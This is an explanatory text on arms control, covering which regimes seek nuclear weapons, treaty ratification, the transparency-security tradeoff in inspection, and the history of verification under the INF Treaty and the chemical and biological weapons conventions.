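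### Personal rule and nuclear weapons

Most statistical studies have found that democracies and autocracies are about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In a draft of an article published in 2014, Way and Weeks suspected that these studies had grouped together very different kinds of autocracy. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and neither the ruling party nor the army has much independent power. They classify Stalin and Mao as personalist dictators, but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin.

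Way and Weeks argue that personalist leaders have more to gain from nuclear weapons. Many of them keep their armies weak for fear of a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between senior Iraqi officers. Nuclear weapons offer such a leader protection from foreign attack, and the scientists who build them are less able than generals to seize power. Personalist leaders also have fewer colleagues who can object to the cost. North Korea kept paying for its programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved.

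To test this, Way and Weeks followed each country from 1946 to 2009, or until it acquired nuclear weapons. For the years up to 1999, they measured personal rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. They ran the analysis with Singh and Way's dates for weapons programmes, and again with Jo and Gartzke's.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
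|---|---|---|
| Personalist regimes: share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| All other governments: share of years | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes compared with others, after controls | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |

The odds in the last row come from models that control for a country's number of neighbours, military capabilities, income per head and time since it last had a programme. The models exclude countries with very small economies. Way and Weeks left out measures of past conflict because personalist leaders get into more disputes, so controlling for disputes would remove part of the effect they wanted to estimate. Adding such measures in separate tests made little difference.

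If personalist regimes are simply slow at building bombs, counting the years they spend trying exaggerates how much personalist rule affects a leader's decision to try. Libya's failed programme alone contributes more than 30 years to the total. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated how likely each government was to start a programme in a given year. In their simplest model, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely to do so. That estimate is less certain, because it depends on only 17 starts and some versions were significant only at the 10 percent level.

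A state can also want nuclear weapons without breaking an agreement. Mao's China had never promised to forgo them, and the data include more than twenty years before the NPT opened for signature. But a state that never wants a weapon has no reason to cheat on a ban, so personal rule is still a useful warning sign in a treaty partner.

### Restraint between enemies at war

States also make agreements about how to fight, and researchers can observe many more violations of these than of arms treaties. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, assumes that international law works only where the parties can enforce it on themselves. Morrow (2014) argues that when two states have both ratified a treaty on the laws of war, each expects the other to follow it if they fight and can answer violations in kind. Some governments will still break the rules for military advantage,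 and individual soldiers will break them without orders.

Morrow studied wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he rated both sides' conduct on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, his most important finding is that compliance improves when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. This suggests that agreements can restrain even states that are at war with each other.

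The laws of war are only a partial guide to arms limits, though. Troops under gas attack know about it at once, and their side may be able to retaliate within weeks, while a secret missile factory can stay hidden for years. A successful breakout may also leave the victim too weak to retaliate. Arms limits should be easier to keep in one respect, because governments control weapons programmes more tightly than they control soldiers in battle. Joint ratification is also less useful for predicting which arms treaties will last, because a treaty between two rivals normally takes effect only after both have ratified it, so there is no variation to study.

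### Why hawks get treaties ratified more easily

In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Republican presidents have generally won larger majorities for arms control than Democrats have, even though Democrats tend to support it more. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), explain this with a model in which each politician values a given level of military spending at

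*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about influence abroad. Hawks have a higher *g*. Suppose both countries spend 20 percent and a treaty would cut both to 10 percent. The values of *g* below are illustrative.

| | No treaty | Both sides cut | Only the rival cheats |
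|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** (*g* = 1.2) | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| **Dove** (*g* = 0.3) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

A hawkish president gains from an arms treaty only if the rival complies, whereas a dovish president, who would like to spend less on arms whatever the rival does, gains either way. Most senators know less about the rival than the president does. They can infer that a treaty is probably safe if a hawk signs it, but they can infer little if a dove does.

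A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence, usually by agreeing to spend more on forces that the treaty does not limit. The senator's endorsement reassures colleagues even when they know about the concession, because the senator would have demanded a larger one for an unsafe deal.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties, each with one signed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat. The Senate approved Nixon's SALT I agreement by 88 votes to 2, and nobody voted against George W. Bush's 2002 treaty on strategic warheads. Carter was close to trading higher defence spending for votes on SALT II when a series of crises hardened American views of the Soviet Union, and he withdrew the treaty. Obama won approval for New START by 71 votes to 26 after agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, but only 32 percent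 of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty. In both pairs the Democrat's treaty came years after the Republican's, so the president's party was not the only difference.

The theory is about getting a treaty approved, but it also implies that a treaty will reduce total military effort by less than its limits suggest if the president has to win votes for it by promising new weapons. As Republicans and Democrats move further apart, the president has to promise more, and Democratic presidents have more reason to make agreements that don't need ratification. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine any arms control deal that a significant group in Congress would not oppose. But a later president can more easily abandon a deal that the Senate never approved. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, and the United States left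 it three years later under a new president.

### Upheaval as an opening

Vaynman argues that political volatility can encourage agreements between adversaries, even though nobody knows what the next government will do. She uses "volatility" to mean changes in a country's politics that might alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state gains 4 from a limit on weapons if its rival complies and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Having no agreement is worth 0. Close monitoring subtracts 1, for money spent and secrets lost, but it catches cheating early enough to reduce the loss from 6 to 1.

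| Chance that the rival will comply | Value without monitoring | Value with close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.0 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.5 |

A state that sees only a 10 percent chance that its rival will cooperate will refuse any agreement. If upheaval in the rival country raises that estimate to 50 percent, a closely monitored agreement becomes worth the risk. Vaynman calls this route to an agreement "risking". In the other route, "hedging", a state starts out 90 percent confident in its rival and can rely on an informal understanding. When upheaval makes it less confident, it may want a written agreement with some simple exchange of information.

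In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman tested the theory with her dataset of agreements between adversaries. She reported that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. As she expected, volatility led to light monitoring between states that had been fairly cooperative and intrusive monitoring between states that had been intense competitors.

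The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers discussed with him how much verification to demand, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty three months later, with extensive inspections. She treats the Lahore Declaration of 1999 as a case of hedging after changes of government in India and Pakistan. In it, the two countries agreed on measures such as notice of missile tests, but they were fighting in Kashmir within months.

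The Soviet case doesn't clearly separate the effect of uncertainty from that of conditions more favorable to arms control. Gorbachev was an unfamiliar leader, but he also wanted to limit arms more than his predecessors had, and the weak Soviet economy gave him a reason to do so. Vaynman's statistical evidence from many pairs of states is more useful here, though economic trouble could produce both unrest and interest in arms control in other states too. Her results are also about signing agreements rather than keeping them, and a later change of leadership can bring in someone who wants to leave.

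### Do elections lead to open withdrawal?

Elections regularly replace a leader who made a promise with one who did not. In practice, the United States can also leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one, because presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House of Representatives who argued that George W. Bush needed the consent of Congress to leave the ABM Treaty. In his first term, President Trump left the INF Treaty, the Iran deal, and the Open Skies Treaty, which provided for unarmed observation flights.

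Autocracies also leave treaties openly, as North Korea did in 2003 and Russia did in 2023. Any comparison of withdrawal rates would also have to account for the different treaties that democracies and autocracies join. A better argument is that openness affects how governments defect. A government that can't keep a weapons programme secret has to comply or leave, while one that can may prefer to cheat and keep benefiting from the other side's restraint. The end of the INF Treaty fits this argument, at least on the American account that Russia secretly built a banned missile and denied it. The United States announced its withdrawal before leaving.

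"Democracy" is therefore too broad a category for predicting defection. How well a government can keep secrets should help predict whether it cheats or withdraws, although few cases test this directly. Personal rule has the strongest evidence as a predictor that a state will want a forbidden weapon, but that evidence comes only from nuclear programmes. Turnover makes new agreements more likely and probably makes old ones less secure. These features can all change while a country remains a democracy or an autocracy. Way and Weeks, for example, count China as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang. Their data end in 2009, so anyone applying their finding to China today has to judge how much power Xi Jinping holds personally.

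## When does inspection make an agreement possible, and when does it prevent one?

Rivals rarely agree to thorough inspection, even though it could save both of them much of what they spend on arms. If inspectors would notice any cheating at once, a secretive government could let them in and its rival would not have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of such agreements by the transparency-security tradeoff, the risk that inspectors will learn things that weaken their host.

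### How much monitoring does a deal need?

In their model, State A wants to stop State B from acquiring a new weapon. The two divide benefits worth 1 in each period, and B can secretly pay for an attempt to arm. In a deal, A gives B a larger share than B could otherwise get, and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and the two go back to what they would have done without it, which may be an arms race or a war. The model uses these quantities:

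- *δ* is the weight each state puts on the next period compared with this one.
- *k* is what an attempt to arm costs B.
- *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period.
- *τ* is the chance that A detects an attempt that has failed.
- *S* is the surplus, meaning everything the two states together save by keeping the deal.
- *G* is how much better off B is with the weapon than if A catches and punishes it.

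B will keep the deal if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλG*

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt costs *k* now and has a chance *λ* of bringing *G* in the next period, which B discounts by *δ*. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus for complying, because A would rather end the deal than offer more. B loses that reward if A discovers the cheating, either by seeing the finished weapon or by detecting a failed attempt, which happens with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

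Suppose *δ* is 0.95, so that all present and future benefits are worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Suppose also that the deal saves the two states 1 of those 20, and let *k* be 0.05, *λ* be 0.2 and *G* be 2. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.33, and the penalty is 0.19 + 0.76*τ*. The deal therefore holds if *τ*, A's chance of detecting a failed attempt, is at least 18 percent. The table shows what happens if the weapon is more valuable or easier to build.

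| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*λ*) | Gain from arming (*G*) | Detection needed (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 58% |

Doubling the chance of success matters slightly less than doubling the gain, because a success also gives B away.

If A can monitor B closely enough with satellites and spies, the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which B cooperates with the monitoring. The model suggests that a skilled nuclear state needs closer monitoring than an unskilled one, and that a ban needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 bombs, because a few secret bombs would change the balance of power much more under a ban.

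Inspectors can also make cheating more expensive. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that inspectors usually watch the places where a weapon would be cheapest to build, so a cheat has to build somewhere costlier. In the second row of the table, raising *k* from 0.05 to 0.25 would cut the detection needed from 68 to 42 percent.

### Too little access or too much

Inspection gives each state a new temptation. A could use what it learns to attack B or win an arms race, and B could expel the inspectors and then arm openly. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by acting on its temptation, and there may not be enough value to satisfy both. Coe and Vaynman call this limit on openness the security requirement.

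To see how it works, take the case where *λ* is 0.2 and *G* is 4. Suppose that inspection helps A in a conflict in proportion to how much it detects, and that B loses whatever A gains. The model then gives these limits:

| A's advantage in a conflict if detection is certain | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 51% |

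In the last row no level of inspection is acceptable to both states, because B will cheat if inspectors detect 51 percent of failed attempts, and A will be tempted to exploit what inspectors have seen if they detect 78 percent. The minimum level of inspection also rises from row to row, because a state with a better alternative to the deal has to keep more of the surplus, which leaves less to reward B.

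The first row has no tradeoff, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two states can always make a deal there, however much B would gain by cheating. If inspection were perfect and gave A no military advantage, A would know at once that B had started to arm and could respond just as it would have without the deal. A would have lost nothing by trying, and both sides would save the cost of arming for as long as the deal lasted. On this view, states fail to reach agreements because it is dangerous to let the other side look closely enough, not because the temptation to cheat is strong.

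Perfect inspection solves the problem only if B has little chance of finishing the weapon before A can react. Coe and Vaynman's proof requires that an attempt to arm be cheap and very unlikely to succeed within a single period. In the example, where an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, even certain detection cannot support a deal once *G* passes about 5.3, because the deal gives B a one-period head start, which A could have prevented by attacking before B began. If the chance of success in that period is only 2 percent, a detection rate of 13 percent is enough even when *G* is 10.

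How much inspectors learn depends partly on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. The material is produced slowly in a few large plants. Bomb assembly is quick and small-scale, and could take place at many military bases, where tests might pass for ordinary explosives work. To enforce the second ban, inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to it.

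How much inspectors learn also depends on the host country. In a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites, they learn little that outsiders could not already find out. In a closed country, they may discover corruption, dissent in the army or the poor state of its equipment. In a version of Coe and Vaynman's model where both sides can arm, one state with too much to hide is enough to prevent a deal.

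Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating. In the model, B stays closed even when no deal exists and everyone knows it is arming, because openness would only help A in a conflict. A state that had stopped arming would have the same reason to refuse.

### Iraq and its palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and said it would lift economic sanctions only if Iraq cooperated with inspectors. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. In *Disarming Iraq*, an Arms Control Association panel discussion held before the 2003 invasion, Daryl Kimball credited the inspectors with removing most of the banned capabilities even though Iraq did not fully cooperate. But the inspectors could not convince Washington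 that none of those capabilities remained.

The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had already hidden large programmes from it. Stronger inspections might have settled whether those programmes still existed. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that they had ended, which Coe and Vaynman cite as proof that inspectors could have learned enough at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country, so its success doesn't show that an Iraqi government would have agreed to the same access.

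Saddam Hussein had good reasons not to agree to inspections. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and inspectors would have learned how his guards protected him. The security organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether admitting the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

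*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also uses captured Iraqi records, argues that the bigger problem was that Saddam came to believe no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In August 1991 he was already complaining to advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. The chapter does find evidence that he saw the inspections as a threat to his rule, but mostly from later in the decade, especially after 1998. By then the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted him gone and that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power.

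Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes a related trap. Iraq was unlikely to end the sanctions by admitting more about its past programmes, and would not end them by continuing to deny the programmes either. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which summarises this part of Braut-Hegghammer's work, subordinates feared that disclosing anything new would anger him, even when they had permission.

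These explanations are compatible but have different implications. If the tradeoff was the obstacle, a way to search the palaces without exposing Saddam's security could have produced a deal. If he expected no reward for complying, safer inspections would not have been enough, because in the model *S* deters cheating only when B expects to receive its share. The tradeoff explains the disputes over palaces and security offices well, but it explains much less about 1991, when Iraq destroyed its stocks in secret and declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. It is doubtful that Iraq would have accepted such inspections in the early 1990s, so it is also doubtful that the war would have been avoided.

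### Why the great powers limited only their ships

The naval treaties had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because battleships were hard to hide. Aviation was dual-use, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained reserves, so limits on air or land forces would have required inspection inside the great powers.

The great powers knew that inspection could work. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that Allied supervision of German disarmament had been effective. But Germany had lost the First World War and could not refuse inspection. When they discussed general disarmament, France insisted on inspection so that it could be sure Germany remained weaker, and Britain opposed inspection.

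In 1932 the Admiralty warned privately that inspectors might discover how far some British stocks of war material had fallen. The low levels were tolerable only because other countries did not know about them. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States had similar fears about Japanese inspectors seeing the defences of the Philippines. No agreement on land or air forces followed.

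This is good evidence, because the officials gave these reasons to each other and not just to foreign governments. But part of the British fear doesn't quite fit the model, in which the danger of inspection is that it helps a rival to fight. Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, and some ministers feared that inspection would show France how little the guarantee was worth. Inspection would then also have made France lose confidence in Britain.

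Coe and Vaynman also consider whether states preferred to limit weapons that were useful for attack, but they find little support for this in the records. Governments discussed the distinction, though each tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive. States could also have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, military and civilian. Coe and Vaynman note that such a ban would have been much easier to monitor without inspectors, because any vehicle factory would have been a violation. However, the economic cost would have been enormous, and their model does not cover deals of this kind.

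### Two rounds of talks on missiles

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. The agreements that followed mostly avoided this tradeoff. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where the two sides could not agree on inspections.

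Coe and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where visitors would learn little about its forces, so it did not reject inspection on principle. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers that would have required inspections, which the Soviet Union refused and American officials privately disliked. By the time of SALT I in 1972, satellites had made some inspections unnecessary. The two countries could reliably count missile launchers by satellite, but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited launchers.

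The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were harder to watch. They were small, and their mobile launchers could move at night, so satellites might miss them. In the first round of talks, which broke off in 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused because it thought inspectors would discover the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American critics called the proposal the "Fruit Loops" plan because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the cereal, but they were more worried about access to stealth technology and radar, and the CIA recommended having no inspections.

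Inspection was especially difficult at one Soviet factory because it produced both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and looked alike from the outside. If inspectors had opened every container that left the factory, the Americans would have learned too much about the permitted missile. But the missiles' second stages had different dimensions, and American engineers found that a type of X-ray sensor at the factory gate could measure them through the container. The inspectors could then tell whether a missile was banned without learning much else about it.

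The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each country monitor the gates of one production site in the other, visit listed sites at short notice, and watch the destruction of the missiles. American officials understood that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations but thought the inspections were good enough. Suspicion continued even with a sensor used for monitoring, and Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

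Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors of conventional forces in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that inspection would mostly embarrass the army, and it would also help Gorbachev supervise his generals. By 1987 the Soviet Union was offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more than the Americans wanted.

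Coe and Vaynman see this as a clean comparison because the countries and missiles were the same, and they reached a deal only once the tradeoff seemed mild rather than severe. The American evidence fits this comparison less well, since much of the evidence that Americans feared inspection comes from 1987, well into the second round. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that Washington had paid little attention to its own exposure before then because it expected Moscow to refuse. The Americans seem to have discovered how severe the tradeoff was only when Moscow might accept their proposal.

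### Did trust come first?

In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) use the INF Treaty to argue that verification depends on trust, though people often treat it as a substitute. In their view, letting in inspectors exposes a country to harm, so a leader will do it only if he already trusts the other side not to take advantage. They write that Gorbachev came to trust Reagan at the summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. In 1986 he accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces in Europe, despite opposition from the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. In June 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites.

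The two accounts use some of the same evidence. Akhromeyev repeatedly accused Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator who supported the conventional inspections, of treason. Wheeler and colleagues take this as a sign that the risks seemed real and that Gorbachev accepted them because he trusted that Reagan would not want to exploit what the inspectors learned. Coe and Vaynman think Gorbachev had decided that the risks were small because the other side could do little damage with that information.

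Gorbachev's conduct in April 1987 is hard to explain by trust. At a meeting with George Shultz, the American secretary of state, he accused the administration of practising "extortion" on its partner, but he also proposed highly intrusive inspections of missiles. Wheeler and colleagues could reply that he trusted Reagan personally but doubted that a weakened president could deliver. They also accept that Soviet economic weakness helped make the concessions possible, and that personal trust could not have replaced inspection because officials in both governments remained deeply suspicious. Most plausibly, trust made Gorbachev more willing to accept inspection, and limiting what the inspectors could see made it easier for both governments to agree.

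### Making inspection safer

The gate sensor is one way to ease the tradeoff. Negotiators can also exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection, since in Coe and Vaynman's model imperfect monitoring can be enough to make an agreement possible. They use the model to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this omission as a gap in the agreement. Visits to those bases could have given the United States information for bombing them, and Iran might have refused any deal that allowed such visits.

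A third party could do the inspecting and report only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the tradeoff, because the rival learns nothing else. But both sides have to believe that the inspectors will report any cheating and keep everything else secret. Iraq had reason to doubt that UNSCOM, a third-party inspectorate, would keep its secrets, since the CIA had infiltrated it.

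Better satellites and other sensors can reduce the need for inspectors. If a rival can already watch from orbit without a treaty, signing one exposes no new secrets. But new technology can also worsen the tradeoff between transparency and security when it becomes part of an agreement. In a seminar described in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Vaynman discussed whether tools such as artificial intelligence, very small satellites and autonomous vehicles would make cooperation more likely. These tools might help detect violations, but the same information could reveal other capabilities or targets. Negotiators may therefore find a sensor more useful if it collects less information.

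### How much do three rivalries prove?

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They calculated this from inflation-adjusted spending in a standard dataset on national military capabilities. The figure shows that the theory applies to some of the most expensive rivalries in history, but not that the tradeoff caused all of that spending, because states would have spent much of the money under any treaty they were likely to sign. Three rivalries are also a small sample.

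Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. The cases do cover the range of periods, weapons and types of state they wanted. They judged the severity of the tradeoff largely from what officials said during the negotiations. Those statements may be unreliable, because a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can complain that inspectors are spies. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would not have considered safe, because they expected the Soviet Union to take the blame for refusing. A stronger test would rate the tradeoff for many pairs of rivals before checking which of them reached agreements.

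Many earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that American hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how much monitoring was enough, and that without the tradeoff the government could have adopted whatever level its most sceptical faction wanted. This holds only if some level would have satisfied the sceptics. Wheeler and colleagues describe influential officials in Reagan's first term who assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating even when they had no direct evidence. These officials took apparent compliance as a disguise, so inspectors could not have reassured them by finding no violations.

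Domestic politics can also determine how severe the tradeoff seems. Inspection threatened Akhromeyev's army much more than it threatened Gorbachev, so the Soviet position depended on which man won the argument.

The theory explains why comparing treaties with and without inspections is misleading. States accept the risks of inspection when a weapon is easy to hide, but can do without inspectors when it is easy to see, as battleships and missile silos are. Treaties with inspections therefore tend to cover the weapons on which cheating is most tempting. Even if these treaties were violated as often as others, inspection might still be preventing a great deal of cheating.

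Coe and Vaynman offer much more evidence about whether states make agreements than about whether they keep them. In their model, states make a deal only if neither would gain by breaking it, so nobody cheats unless something changes. Real agreements do break down, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan, which their theory does not explain. A government could use the model to work out what inspection it needs when it signs, but it would have to repeat the calculation whenever the weapon became easier to build, the monitoring got worse or the other side had more to gain by cheating.

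## Did inspection make the chemical weapons ban work better than the biological one?

Comparing the biological and chemical weapons bans gives a rough test of what inspection achieves once a treaty is in force, because nearly every country has joined both but only the chemical ban has inspectors.

### How the two bans work

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. The ban depends on purpose because a laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine. Members had nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use, and nobody checked whether they did.

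Under the biological weapons ban, a member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The first such complaint came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many send nothing, and the small office that collects the declarations can't verify them.

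The negotiators accepted so little checking partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspection on its soil, and partly because the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and so was giving up nothing it still wanted.

The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Each member must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and OPCW inspectors watch their destruction. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), they carried out 200 of these industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 130 were at plants that make ordinary chemicals but might be able to switch to weapons. Roughly 4,000 plants of that type are open to inspection, so at this rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 30 years.

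Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council within 12 hours can stop the visit. The host can still protect its secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers and negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter. It can also wait up to 108 hours after they land before letting them inside the site's perimeter.

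No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused could cite that as proof of innocence. Four and a half days is also long enough to empty a small laboratory. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, because a government can't be sure its rivals will never use it. But that threat has probably weakened after almost 30 years without a request.

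### Why the biological ban never got inspectors

Members of the biological convention spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol with similar verification measures. It would have required declarations from biodefence laboratories and some other sites, allowed short visits to check those declarations, and set up an organisation to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further work on it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. That December they proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

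The first American objection had a technical basis. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and a supply of recognisable ingredients, but a biological programme can use the same fermenters as a vaccine plant and doesn't need a stockpile. A state could keep a few vials of bacteria and grow the rest in a crisis, because 20 doublings turn a gram into a tonne, given enough fermenters and nutrients.

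The second objection reflected the tradeoff between transparency and security. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The government considered the project defensive and therefore legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

The negotiations might have failed even if the United States had stayed in them. Iran and several other developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on biological exports, and the exporting countries refused.

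In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and its seven topics include compliance and verification. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from the specialist reporting service CBW Events, describes most of the draft text as agreed or provisionally agreed, though none of it is final until members agree on the whole. The August 2026 session produced only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that export controls were still among the most contested subjects and that the group had five negotiating days left. On 7 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief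 warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A review conference will consider the group's recommendations in 2027.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise while developing weapons for the military. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak. Its researchers worked with anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to make some bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

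Outsiders got their best early evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme from an accident. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. By 1984 the United States was formally accusing the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a history of the American findings by the official then responsible for them. But proof about Sverdlovsk came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that was downwind of the laboratory on 2 April. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

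Defectors showed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, under an arrangement outside the treaty. Their hosts had cleaned the laboratories and stalled for time, but the visitors still saw equipment that was hard to explain as medical research, such as chambers for testing explosive dispersal. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail.

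Alibek's account also suggests that Soviet inspection of American sites might have helped. He said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States had its own secret programme, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. If more senior officials shared this belief, earlier visits might have weakened one of their reasons for cheating. The visits might also have made no difference, since a government that wanted the weapons could have dismissed what its visitors saw.

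The programme could have killed an enormous number of people. According to Alibek, one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilisation. In 1970 the World Health Organization estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax, released upwind of a city of 500,000, could kill 95,000 people.

It is much less clear that the weapons gave the Soviet Union a military advantage. Anthrax usually takes days to make people ill, so it would not stop an advancing army, and a change in the wind could send it the wrong way. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons that could destroy cities more reliably. It also could not use a secret arsenal to deter anyone. Alibek described plans to load plague and smallpox onto long-range missiles, but outsiders have found little evidence of how commanders meant to use these weapons. The violation therefore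 took a huge effort but probably did little to change the military balance.

Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Ford reports that in 2005 the United States judged that Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010 it saw no sign that Russian research had a forbidden purpose, but could not tell whether Russia had fully disposed of what it inherited. From 2021 the State Department again reported an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Without access to the laboratories, outsiders can't easily tell whether the American findings changed because Russia's conduct changed or only because the intelligence did.

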